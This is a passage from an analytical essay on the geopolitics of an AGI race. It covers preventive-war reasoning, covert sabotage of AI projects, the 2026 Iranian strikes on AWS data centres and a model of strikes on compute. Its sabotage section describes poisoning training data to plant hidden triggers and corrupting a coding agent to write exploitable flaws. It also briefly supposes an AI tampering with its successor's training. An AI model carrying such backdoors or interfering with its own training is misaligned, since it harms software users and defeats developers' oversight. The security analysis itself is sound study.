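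A rival could also tamper with the evidence. Rendall and colleagues warn that AGI could make deception much easier, including by third parties who might want two great powers to fight. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had secretly broken into its computer systems, so each side could think it had a good chance of winning.

These gaps explain some of the demand for better intelligence, such as CNAS's call for Washington to improve its tracking of Chinese AI. They can also lead a government to assume the worst. If it cannot see a rival's algorithms, it may plan for the best ones the rival could plausibly have.

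### Why AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test

A nuclear test gives other countries unusually clear evidence that the country that conducted it can build a bomb. Seismic instruments thousands of miles away can record the explosion, and aircraft can often collect radioactive particles afterwards. Observers may still disagree about the bomb's size.

AI development has no event like this. A new model may be better than people at programming but worse at running a long project. Researchers already disagree about whether AI systems have started to drive their own improvement. Rendall and colleagues think early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible now, given how much AI coding agents contribute to AI engineering. If experts cannot agree when anyone can buy and test the leading models, a foreign intelligence service will have great difficulty judging unreleased models inside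 a closed laboratory.

The nuclear comparison has a limit, because a nuclear test comes too late for a state that wants to prevent a bomb. Governments that considered attacking nuclear programmes had to look for earlier signs, such as reactors and enrichment plants. But a bomb needs a known minimum of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so analysts had something to measure. The nearest equivalent in AI is compute, and nobody knows how much of it superintelligence requires. Better algorithms also keep reducing the amount needed for any given ability.

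The quality of a threatened state's evidence can affect whether it attacks. In a model by Patell and Guest, the state attacks if p × V is greater than c, where p is the chance that its rival will use a decisive advantage against it, V is the harm this would do, and c is the harm it would suffer from a preventive conflict. If c is 30 and V is 100, the state will attack if it estimates p at more than 30 percent.

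Suppose that its leader initially sees a 5 percent chance that a rival has begun an intelligence explosion and will use the result against them. An agency then reports a suspicious sign, such as a company suddenly withdrawing chips from its customers. If this sign would appear in 80 percent of cases where the danger is real and 20 percent of cases where it is not, the leader's estimate should rise to about 17 percent. A second, independent sign of the same quality would raise it to about 46 percent, which is enough to attack even though there would still be a 54 percent chance that the danger was not real.

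The leader could also be wrong to treat the signs as independent. If the company withdrew its chips and stopped publishing for the same commercial reason, the second sign adds almost nothing, and the leader's estimate should stay close to 17 percent. This problem hardly arises with a nuclear test, because a single sign can be enough. A sign that appeared in 95 percent of real cases and only one in 1,000 false ones would raise the leader's estimate from 5 percent to 98 percent.

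Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He also sees no obvious threshold at which to attack. A government could choose one, such as the size of a training run or a score on a test of research ability, but a low threshold would lead it to attack ordinary commercial projects, while a high one might let the rival finish before anyone noticed.

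Mazarr's point is a strong reason to expect caution, but governments do not always wait for reliable intelligence. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. However, Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so attacking on faulty intelligence was much less dangerous than it would be against the United States or China.

### How uncertainty can push leaders either way

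RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of a paper on preventive action against AI programmes, says that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to act especially powerful, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or how close the danger is.

Both effects appear in the example above. If one agency puts the danger at 5 percent and another at 75 percent, a leader who trusts them equally will estimate it at 40 percent. That is over the threshold, even though one agency sees almost no threat. Attacking now means a loss of 30, while doing nothing means an expected loss of 40.

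But the leader could also wait for better evidence. If a clear warning were certain to come in time, they could attack only if the threat proved real, at an expected cost of 0.4 × 30, or 12. Waiting would then be much better than attacking at once. If the warning would come in time in only half of the real cases, waiting would cost 26, which is still slightly better. Waiting becomes the worse choice only if the chance of a timely warning falls below about 36 percent. (This assumes that warnings are never false and that a later attack would work as well as an early one.)

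Leaders' expectations about the speed of an intelligence explosion could affect their decisions even before one begins. Those who expect it to take years can wait a while for clearer evidence. But if they expect it to take weeks, inside a building that spies cannot enter, they may decide that no useful warning will come and treat their uncertainty as a reason to act early.

Better information about a rival's progress can also make an attack more likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the AGI race with real options, a method for valuing the freedom to wait before taking an irreversible step. In this model, the ability to verify each other's AGI research slows the race during development but makes the final "breakout" stage less stable. The model concerns the decision to deploy AGI and does not include bombing, but a state considering an attack would face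 a similar problem. Inspections would give it a reason to wait if they showed that its rival was years from AGI, but could prompt the attack they were meant to prevent if the rival was only weeks away.

### What leaders should be told

Clark thinks the RAND study presents AI policy experts with a dilemma. Convincing leaders that AI could transform the world may make them more willing to attack a rival, but keeping quiet would leave governments unprepared for an enormously important technology. He thinks future conflict over AI will probably depend on whether national leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything.

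This gives too much weight to one belief. A leader who is sure that AGI will be decisive may also be sure that bombing a data centre would lead to nuclear war. On the RAND study's own account, that leader has little reason to attack. Experts can therefore use the same briefing to explain what AI might do, how poor the evidence about a rival's progress is, and how badly an attack could go. An honest briefing would also include Fearon's reasons for thinking nuclear deterrence will survive.

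Staying quiet about AGI also has dangers. Rendall and colleagues note that complacency may make preventive war less likely, but could also lead states to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI. American experts also can't keep Chinese or Russian leaders from forming their own views, especially when the heads of AI companies make dramatic predictions in public. A leader who first takes AGI seriously during a crisis will have less time to hear the arguments against attacking.

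Sarah Kreps gives a very different answer in "Racing toward clarity", her essay in the 2025 collection she wrote with colleagues. She argues that the main danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when states have to guess at each other's progress and intentions. In her view, developing AGI faster could shorten this period and make relations between the great powers more stable.

Her argument conflicts with Burdette and Demelash's finding that rapid change makes an attack more likely. The disagreement depends on whether shortening the ambiguous period reduces the total risk more than the faster pace increases it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the period lasts ten years and the risk of attack is 2 percent each year, the total risk is about 18 percent. Cutting the period to three years reduces the total to about 6 percent if the annual risk stays the same. But if the faster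 pace frightens rivals and raises the annual risk to 8 percent, the total rises to about 22 percent. In this example, speeding up reduces the total risk only if the annual risk stays below about 6.5 percent.

Kreps's case for acceleration also depends on AGI being less decisive than many of the people racing to build it believe. If AGI spreads quickly and leaves nuclear deterrence intact, its arrival would reassure a trailing state. But if AGI gives the leader a decisive advantage, the trailing state would become certain of the threat just as it was losing its last chance to attack.

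### RAND's crisis exercises

Since no government has faced a crisis over AGI, researchers have tried to learn from simulated ones. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. Many belong to a series called "Day After AGI", which uses RAND's Infinite Potential platform. Its scenarios include Cyber Surprise, Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots. Girven, who writes about the series for RAND, says the exercises are a way to bring "structured feedback" to a field that is still largely speculative.

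Each scenario in *Infinite Potential*, such as Two Moonshots, presents an acute crisis for American national or economic security that is also a step towards a world transformed by AI (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the participants work out what the crisis means. In four runs of another scenario, Robot Insurgency, the players formed a mock Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, and had to recommend a US government response (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025).

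Exercises like these can show which options occur to people under pressure, what information they ask for and where they misunderstand each other. For example, if groups keep asking how anyone could know that a foreign laboratory had begun an intelligence explosion, officials learn about a gap in their intelligence while there is still time to work on it.

They are much weaker evidence about whether China or Russia would attack. The players in this format take the American side and have not spent their careers inside the Chinese Communist Party or the Kremlin. The organisers also choose the crisis and tell the players about it. In reality, the hardest part might be noticing the crisis at all, or persuading a sceptical president that an odd report from a data centre deserved his attention.

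The samples are also small. Even if all four groups in a set of runs made the same choice, that choice might not be typical, because a choice that groups make only 47 percent of the time would still come up four times in a row in about one set out of 20. To learn more about preventive attack, organisers could ask specialists on China and Russia to play those countries' leaders. They could also run some games in which the alarming intelligence was false, without telling the players which games those were, and count how often the players attacked anyway.

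## Covert sabotage of AI projects

A state that decided to act against a rival's AI project would probably begin in secret, because secret damage is less likely to start a war. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes two crisis games, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. The sabotage slowed both projects but did not stop them. MIRI is a Californian nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, and its essay criticises Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the name Hendrycks and colleagues give to deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage.

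### What saboteurs could do

An attacker could try to make a training run fail or produce a worse model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, expect developers to detect this fairly easily, because developers test their models and save copies throughout training. A developer who finds damage can return to the last good copy, losing roughly the time between the damage and its discovery. The attacker could usually pass the damage off as an ordinary fault.

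Suppose such sabotage delays the leading developer by five days in every 30, reducing it to five-sixths of its normal speed. A rival seven months behind would then need 42 months to catch up. Sabotage on this scale would not stop an intelligence explosion either. A leader with a tenfold speedup would still advance more than eight times as fast as the rival.

Banerjee and Aarne worry more about what they call subversion, in which the attacker makes a model serve the attacker's interests. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger, and an outsider who plants text on the public internet cannot be sure it will survive the developer's filters. An insider would have a better chance of getting it into the training data. In a scenario they set in 2028, Chinese intelligence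 corrupts an American coding agent so that it writes exploitable flaws into American software, and the developer takes nine months to notice. Subversion would suit a state that could not stop a rival's project but could tamper with its training data.

Damage to power or cooling could last much longer. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) visited a large AI data centre with former special forces soldiers. Its security lead told them that recovery from a strike on one key component would take at least six months, and perhaps a year. The paper puts the cost of the strike at $20,000 to $30,000 and the value of the site at $2 billion. Six months is most of the average American lead over China. But the recovery estimate comes from one unnamed person and concerns a physical strike on a single site. A company with several sites could move its most important work to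 another, and a cyberattack that cut the power without breaking anything might stop work for only hours or days.

An attacker could pass off one burnt-out transformer as an accident, but could hardly do the same with three in one week. China and Russia both have some of the means for covert sabotage. Chinese hackers have already gained access to American infrastructure networks, and European governments accuse Russia of hiring people to commit sabotage.

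Insiders could help with any of these attacks. Harris and Harris warn that Chinese intelligence exploits family and financial ties to mainland China, including those of American citizens. A company might quickly repair the damage an insider caused, yet spend months checking everything else that person had touched. The attacking state can deny involvement until investigators find the insider, who may confess. Excluding everyone with ties to China would weaken the American lead in AI, because researchers of Chinese origin are an important part of it.

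Tampered parts are harder to remove. Harris and Harris write that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors, and that moving production elsewhere would take years. A hidden flaw can look like a manufacturing defect, though a series of failures in parts from one country would raise suspicion. China could also slow an American project without tampering. Harris and Harris expect it to divert generators and transformers to its own data centres, and expect American buyers to blame the delay on high demand.

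### When theft is better than sabotage

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and could stay competitive that way even if its own industry fell behind. That would weaken its motive for sabotage. A reply below the essay defends the MAIM proposal and argues that stealing weights is itself a kind of maiming attack because it reduces the leader's relative advantage.

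Sabotage could also put the theft at risk. Spies who can copy files might also be able to damage a training run, but damage leads to an investigation that may expose them.

However, stolen weights capture a model at one moment, and the thief still needs chips to run it. The top American labs have far more compute, so they could run many more copies of the same model. If those copies did AI research, the Americans would soon pull ahead again. Russia, which has no comparable project, would probably gain even less from stealing weights.

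A state might therefore combine theft with sabotage. In one possible sequence that national security professionals described to Harris and Harris, an American lab gets noticeably close to superintelligence, and China steals what it needs to reproduce the work. China then deniably sabotages the lab while its own companies complete the work. Theft makes sabotage more attractive in the last stage of the race, when even a short delay could decide who finishes first. The plan requires Chinese intelligence to recognise that stage, which would be very difficult from outside.

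### Norwegian heavy water, 1943

During the Second World War, German physicists wanted heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, for a nuclear reactor. They got it from the Vemork plant in occupied Norway. Output in the area had reached 100 kilograms a month by the start of 1942, according to *1943 the heroes of telemark*, a history by Hydro, the company that owned the plant. A British glider raid in November 1942 failed, and 41 men died. The British then sent Norwegian commandos, who reached the plant on the night of 27 February 1943, according to Archaeology's *The Secrets of Sabotage*. The commandos destroyed the heavy-water equipment and a large part of the stock.

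The commando raid stopped production for about six months, until the Germans rebuilt the equipment. They also closed the surrounding Hardanger Plateau until the end of the war, according to *The Vemork Action*, an account republished by the CIA. The Allies then turned to open force, sending 140 American bombers to attack the site on 16 November 1943. The bombing killed many people, and Hydro says the Germans then gave up making heavy water there. On 20 February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the remaining material towards Germany.

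Writers disagree about whether this affected Germany's chances of building a bomb. Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* suggests that the months-long setback may well have prevented a German victory. Physics World's *A daring raid*, a book review, calls the effect "rather limited" because the bomb project was short of money and full of internal disputes. The physicists could also have used graphite instead of heavy water, as Enrico Fermi did in his 1942 reactor. The second view is more convincing, since a few lost months matter much less to a project with many other problems.

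An attacker could make the same mistake about what a rival AI project most needs. It might disable the project's largest data centre and then find that the project could rent chips elsewhere, or that its main obstacle was a research problem.

### Stuxnet and fast16

The United States and Israel used the Stuxnet malware against Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges at Natanz. It made the machines spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. Around 1,000 centrifuges broke in late 2009 and early 2010, and security researchers discovered the malware in June 2010. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet damaged about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected.

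The length of the delay is uncertain. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration internally estimated it at 18 months to two years. Sceptics pointed out that Iranian enrichment had steadily recovered. Both could be right, because a programme can produce more than it did before an attack and still be behind where it would otherwise have been.

An AI project that lost the same proportion of its chips, 11 percent, could replace them in under six weeks if its compute was tripling every year, in line with the world total, and if it could buy the chips. MIRI adds that AI chips are spread across sites with different equipment and operators, and that a victim could switch off the power before the damage spread.

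A closer precedent for spoiling a training run came to light in April 2026. Fast16, malware from 2005, silently altered the results of precise engineering and physics calculations. Schneier (2026) writes in *Fast16 Malware* that it was almost certainly state-sponsored, probably American, and used against Iran. SecurityWeek reports evidence that Iran used one of the affected programs in nuclear weapons work, though researchers have not confirmed the exact targets. Paganini, in *Fast16*, quotes the researchers calling the attack a "harbinger" of sabotage against very expensive computing of national importance. A frontier training run is computing of this kind, but its developers have the advantage of being able to test the finished model.

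The Allies were already at war with Germany, and Iran had no nuclear weapons. Neither group of saboteurs faced the danger that China or Russia would face in attacking an American project.

### Whether a cyberattack works only once

Many cyberattacks rely on a flaw the defender does not know about. Once defenders discover the attack, they can repair the flaw, look for similar ones and disconnect vital machines from outside networks. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask whether the number of usable methods might eventually fall to zero, but leave the question open. If it did, sabotage could delay a rival but not hold it back indefinitely. Banerjee and Aarne add that even powerful states have a limited supply of flaws unknown to defenders and may not want to use them on minor targets.

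Vemork fits this argument, because the Germans tightened security after the commando raid and the Allies had to use other methods. Fast16 is evidence against it, since the malware stayed out of public view for about two decades. The difference may be how much damage each attack did. Small errors in a calculation can pass unnoticed for years, but a thousand broken centrifuges lead someone to look for the cause. An attacker may therefore have to choose between one large delay and many small ones.

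The argument is also weaker for other kinds of sabotage. A company can repair some software flaws in days, but replacing suspect transformers may take years, and software updates can't prevent employees from taking bribes. Even a failed attack can slow the project, because a lab works less efficiently when it isolates its systems and restricts what its researchers can see.

### Security at American AI companies

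RAND warned in 2024 that protecting the weights of rapidly improving models would take far more investment than companies were on course to make. In April 2025, Harris and Harris wrote that the leading American labs were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that Chinese Communist Party spies were inside them. One researcher told them of a running joke that the researcher's own company was the leading Chinese AI lab. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, but the sources are unnamed, so readers cannot check most of the claims. Harris and Harris also acknowledged that most labs had improved their security somewhat since the previous year.

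*America's Endangered AI* (Foreign Affairs, March 2026) still describes American cyberdefences as inadequate. It cites a Google engineer charged in 2024 with stealing more than 2,000 pages of AI trade secrets. It also cites flaws that outside researchers found in Nvidia's systems in 2025, although there is no evidence that attackers had used them. Some companies take strong precautions. Anthropic, for example, reportedly requires several employees to jointly approve access to its most sensitive model weights. Most of this evidence concerns theft and is less useful for judging whether a saboteur could cripple a company.

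Banerjee and Aarne think secret tampering gets too little attention. Companies have a strong commercial reason to prevent outages, and theft is getting more attention. These priorities leave an opening for an attacker who wants to corrupt a model without shutting anything down.

MIRI asked in 2025 why states were not already sabotaging each other's AI projects. Banerjee and Aarne offer a possible answer. They consider attempts to degrade models unlikely as long as the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build AGI and AI is not essential to weapons development. They expect such attacks to become plausible in the near future as those conditions change.

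### How AI changes attack and defence

In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese operators had used its models to target about 30 companies, agencies and institutions. *America's Endangered AI* reports that the company called this the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. The article also reports that more than 60 Iranian-aligned cyber groups, many of them using AI tools, mobilised after American strikes on Iran began in February 2026.

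AI lets an attacker search for flaws faster and replace the ones defenders fix, so a state is less likely to run out of ways to attack. Defenders can use AI to search their own systems first. American companies should have an advantage in this, since Kimi K3 did much worse than the newest frontier models in government hacking tests. But the operators in Anthropic's case used an American model, so a state can attack with better AI than it can build. If it stole the weights, it could also run the model without the developer watching for misuse.

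An AI company can update its own software quickly, but the controllers in a power station or cooling plant often run for years without an update. AI might therefore make a model safer from sabotage while leaving its power and cooling systems exposed.

### Working out who did it

Banerjee and Aarne point out that states hold back from attacking American companies partly because discovery could damage their diplomatic relations and provoke retaliation. The threat of retaliation is weak if the United States can't identify the attacker, so Harris and Harris want the country to improve security until it can trace any successful attack on important AI infrastructure.

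After a failed training run, investigators would first have to establish whether there had been an attack. If ordinary faults spoil 20 runs for every one that saboteurs spoil, a failed run has about a 5 percent chance of having been sabotaged. A clue that appears in 60 percent of sabotage cases and 10 percent of ordinary faults would raise that chance to 23 percent, which is a poor basis for retaliation.

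Identifying the attacker can be just as hard. Two decades after someone wrote fast16, Schneier can say only that it is probably American. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communication patterns, which might let a third state frame China for an attack on an American company. They also imagine an attack by a swarm of AI agents with no clear operator. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that an AI with goals its developers did not intend could tamper with its successor's training. A company that found corrupted training data might have to suspect a foreign intelligence service, an angry employee or its own AI.

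Governments can act without proof that would hold up in court. Few states have both the skill and the motive to sabotage a frontier project, so Washington might blame Beijing immediately, even for an accident. Deniability would offer the least protection in a crisis, when leaders already expected an attack. Deniability also makes sabotage less useful as a warning, because the victim has to know who is threatening it and what it must stop doing.

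## Military strikes on data centres and chip factories

A state willing to act openly could attack a rival's AI project with drones, missiles or bombs. One country has already attacked commercial data centres this way, though not to stop an AI project.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Gulf data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a nearby explosion damaged the third, in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports structural damage, power failures and water damage from fire suppression systems. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the strikes as the first documented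 time that a military operation deliberately targeted data centres.

AWS divides each region into separate "availability zones" with their own power, cooling and networks, so that the others can take over if one fails. The Emirati region had three zones and lost two at once, which was more than the system was designed to handle. Several large banks, payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruptions. Amazon told customers to move their work out of the region.

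In mid-September the damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, and Amazon had set no date for finishing repairs, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that some customer data is permanently lost. The first drones may not have caused all of this, because Iran seems to have kept attacking. Drones struck again on 23 March, according to sysdesign-wiki's *kinetic attack on cloud infrastructure*. In July Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's central Bahrain site with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026), though it had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

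Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it chose the Bahrain site because AWS hosts American military work there. Amazon declined to comment. An Air Force contractor said classified work stays in facilities inside the United States, but the strikes might have affected some contractors' data. According to the Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian policy institute, the Guard Corps also named sites of Oracle, another American cloud company, as "legitimate targets". In *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026), the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV presents the strikes as retaliation for American and Israeli aggression.

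The stated reason makes some military sense. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that the American military's Maven Smart System runs on AWS and that Ukraine runs its battlefield management system on a public cloud. The paper predicts that other states will follow Iran's example.

The strikes took place during a war in which Iran was already under bombardment, so hitting American property added little to the danger it faced, but China or Russia would have to start a war. None of the reported disruptions involved the training of an AI model. The strikes are good evidence that data centres are easy to damage and slow to repair, but they provide very little evidence about whether a state at peace would attack one.

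According to Defense.info, this year's defence authorisation act orders the Pentagon to set up a committee to assess rivals' AI and the risks to American infrastructure. Defense.info also warns that companies face a legal risk when they run civilian and military work in the same building, because the military work can make the whole site a target.

The Strategist, published by an Australian defence institute, was more reassuring and judged that Iran had failed to cause lasting disruption. Operators moved much of the work to other zones and regions, and the services that kept running were those spread over several places. The judgement looks wrong for the buildings, given how long they stayed offline, but it may be right for customers who had copies elsewhere. An AI company with copies of its model weights elsewhere would be in a similar position, and the damage to its project would depend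 on how fast it could replace the lost computing capacity.

### A model of strikes on compute

In 2026 a researcher published a quantitative model of how long losing data centres or chip factories would delay American or Chinese progress towards superintelligence. It measures progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software. If a new training method needs half as much computing for the same result, a country's effective compute doubles without any new chips.

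The model calculates how much an attack would delay a country in reaching a level of effective compute chosen to represent superintelligence. It uses a forecast of the world's chip supply, Epoch AI's data on how much compute each country has and how it is spread among sites, and a model of software progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the software model, more compute produces better algorithms faster. China's share of the world's compute falls from about 14 percent at the start to 9 percent by the time of the strike, on the expectation that the United States will close some of the routes by which China smuggles or rents chips.

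| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest data centres, with 50 to 90 percent of the country's compute, or the leading chip factories | Very little delay from hitting data centres; nearly ten times as much, at most, from hitting factories |
| Medium | Data centres and factories together | About the same maximum delay, but the attack still works later in the race |
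| Maximal | Both, followed by 90 percent of all new compute each month | A much longer delay |

One estimate is that a campaign against compute would cause a delay of roughly one to five years. Only an early attack could cause a delay in the upper part of that range. An attack in the last year before superintelligence would cause a delay of at most three years in any scenario.

To achieve even these results, the attacker would have to hit several dozen targets across data centres and the chip supply chain. Each target could need several hits, since a site may have many halls and more than one connection to the grid. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the task to the Cold War, when the superpowers kept lists of each other's airfields, missile silos and support facilities. A list of data centres would go out of date faster than a list of silos, because companies keep opening new data centres.

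### Why a country could soon replace its chips

Suppose a country's stock of compute is 1 on the day of an attack and would otherwise triple every year, reaching 3^t after t years. This rate is illustrative but close to the current one, since Stanford HAI finds that the world total has been more than tripling annually. If the attack destroys 90 percent of the stock and new chips continue to arrive on schedule, the country has 3^t − 0.9 after t years.

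Without the attack, the stock would have reached 3 units after one year and 9 after two. With the attack, it reaches 3 about three months late, after 1.24 years (when 3^t = 3.9), and 9 about one month late (when 3^t = 9.9). The delay shrinks because the attack destroyed 0.9 units, while the country adds six in the second year alone.

The delay depends on how fast the stock grows. If the stock only doubled each year, the country would be about six months late in reaching the level expected after one year, and three to four months late in reaching the level expected after two.

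Destroying the factories has a very different effect because it slows the later growth of the stock. Suppose the attack leaves every existing chip intact but cuts the supply of new ones to a tenth of what it would have been, and nobody repairs the factories. After t years, the stock is 0.9 + 0.1 × 3^t. The next table compares the two attacks and a combined one, assuming as before that the stock would triple each year without an attack.

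| Attack | Delay to the level already reached | Delay to the level due in one year | Delay to the level due in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of existing compute | 7 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| 90% of new compute | None | 21 months | 24 months |
| Both | 25 months | 25 months | 25 months |

Attacks on chip factories do the most harm while a rival still has to acquire the compute it needs, so factories lose their value as targets late in the race. By then the rival has nearly all of that compute, and attacks on data centres do the most harm. An attacker who waited for convincing evidence of a rival's superintelligence project would probably find that most of the necessary chips were already running.

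The combined attack keeps the country at a tenth of its planned compute while the damage lasts. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, equates a tenfold difference in compute with one to two years of AI progress, which is not far from the 25 months in the table.

Replacement would take longer than the first row implies, because new chips need buildings and electricity. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that how soon a data centre gets power affects its finances more than energy prices or tax breaks do. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost the owner of a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over the site's life. Owners would therefore want to rebuild quickly, but some would have to wait for transformers or a grid connection while their new chips sat in storage.

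### What a government could do with the surviving chips

A country under attack could reassign its remaining chips. In the model, the government can take 90 percent of the surviving compute and of all later additions and give it to the leading AI company, which uses all of it for research.

An attack can reduce the leading company's research compute much less than the country's total compute if the government gives that company most of what survives. Suppose the company has 20 percent of the country's compute (an invented figure) and uses 37 percent of that to serve customers, which is the model's starting value. Its research then uses 12.6 percent of the national total. If an attack destroys 90 percent of the country's compute and the government gives the company nine-tenths of the remainder for research, the company has 9 percent of the old total, a 29 percent reduction in its research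 compute.

If an attack destroyed 80 percent of a country's chips and one company received 90 percent of the rest, that company would have 18 percent of the original total and could do more research than before. In the model, this centralisation almost cancels the delay from a medium strike. When the attacker hits only the supply chain, the leading project can end up further along than it would have been without the attack. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan meant to slow American AI could therefore speed up the leading American project, if it frightened the US government into giving one company most of the country's chips.

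*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers some support for this part of the model. It projects 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China, but argues that these totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one lab to match the Americans.

Pooling chips would not be easy, however, because companies use different hardware and a training run spread over distant sites needs fast connections between them. Hospitals, banks and armed forces would also lose any AI services they relied on when the company stopped serving customers. And a government could seize the chips before any attack. The comparison therefore makes a strike look more futile than it would be against a country that had already centralised its compute.

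### The assumptions that matter most

The model's most important assumption is that the victim keeps building whatever the cost. Its author acknowledges that investors and insurers might back away from data centres that a foreign military was bombing, and that the government would then have to decide whether to pay. There is a hint of this in the Gulf. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a huge data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi, but by September it still had not signed a lease, as MSN reports. The strikes may not have been the reason, but they added a large new risk to an investment worth tens of billions of dollars. If new construction slowed for several years, the delay would be much longer than an estimate based only on replacing what was destroyed.

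The results also depend on fast software progress. The author assumes that surviving chips can support an intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms make up for lost hardware. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related prediction that more efficient algorithms and training spread across many sites will eventually let developers pass the current frontier without big data centres. If progress instead requires large experiments on many chips, destroying the chips would set developers back for longer.

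In the model, attacks destroy only compute and the means of producing it, so researchers and their methods survive. An attacker could cause a longer delay by killing researchers or destroying the national grid, but at a far greater risk of full-scale war.

Finally, the author chose the percentages of compute destroyed that the delays are based on. The model does not simulate air defences, missed targets or the number of missiles required. Its 90 percent figure assumes an extremely successful attack, so a real one would probably destroy less. The short delays from hitting data centres are therefore more convincing, because they are short even under assumptions that favour the attacker.

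A delay might also be worth less to the attacker than its length suggests. In the preventive-war model, postponing a shift in power was worth far less than preventing it. A strike would also give the victim more reason to use superintelligence against the attacker after building it. The victim would probably move its leading project to hardened, scattered sites under military control, which inspectors and spies would find harder to monitor.

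### Why a Chinese strike would be harder than an American one

According to Epoch AI's figures, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so China would have to destroy many more sites than the United States would to do similar damage. If each country destroyed 90 percent of the other's compute, the United States would still have about seven times as much as China.

Distance makes the task even harder. Iran's drones had to cross only a few hundred kilometres of water. The largest American data centre is in Tennessee, more than 10,000 kilometres from China, and China has no network of bases near North America like the American one in the western Pacific. Creirie and Gustafson (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, say the fuel and munitions systems China needs to sustain its forces are brittle, although they find serious weaknesses in American supply lines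 too. China has missiles that can reach Tennessee, but American commanders might mistake them for a nuclear attack.

The United States could reach China more easily and would have fewer targets to hit, but the model's author still considers an American strike enormously difficult. China has air defences and nuclear weapons, and some of the compute that Chinese companies use is in other countries. The United States also has an easier way to slow China down, which is to tighten its controls on chip exports.

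China would gain little from an exchange of strikes. In the model, the United States would retaliate in kind, and China would end up further behind it than before. Russia has no comparable project and would gain even less.

### Chip factories and Taiwan

The chip supply chain is much more concentrated than the data centres. The model's author counts at most about ten frontier chip factories and advanced packaging plants, which join processors to their memory. He or she estimates that destroying them would probably eliminate more than 90 percent of new compute for years. Most of this capacity belongs to TSMC in Taiwan. Competitors such as Samsung and Intel may be a few years behind, and TSMC's skill depends on knowledge spread across so many employees that no one person could rebuild it elsewhere.

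Taiwan is also the one place where China has the advantage of being close. Every important factory on the island is within easy range of Chinese missiles, and China could blockade the island to cut off exports without destroying anything.

Many people have seen Taiwan's chip factories as a "silicon shield", believing that China would not attack an island whose chips it needs. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that American export controls have weakened this protection. If China can't buy the best chips anyway, it has less to lose if they disappear, while the United States would lose the basis of its lead in AI.

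Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also see a reason for China to act soon. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but in 2025 these still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. They think the United States is unlikely to gain much independence from Taiwan before 2030. After that, an attack on the island's factories would do less damage to American AI. Xi Jinping has ordered his military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, so China could be prepared while American companies are still vulnerable.

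But China would also suffer, since TSMC probably makes most of the chips smuggled into the country. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, finds that influential Chinese thinkers do consider TSMC when they weigh the costs and benefits of a war. Stricter American export controls slow Chinese AI, but they also give China less reason to avoid attacking Taiwan and make TSMC's factories a more attractive target.

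China might hope to capture the factories in working order, which would deprive the United States of chips and give China its own supply. Rice University's Baker Institute (2024) expects a forced unification to disrupt technology supply chains for years, whether China captured the industry intact or the fighting wrecked it. Even undamaged factories would need parts and service from foreign suppliers such as ASML, which would be unlikely to cooperate.

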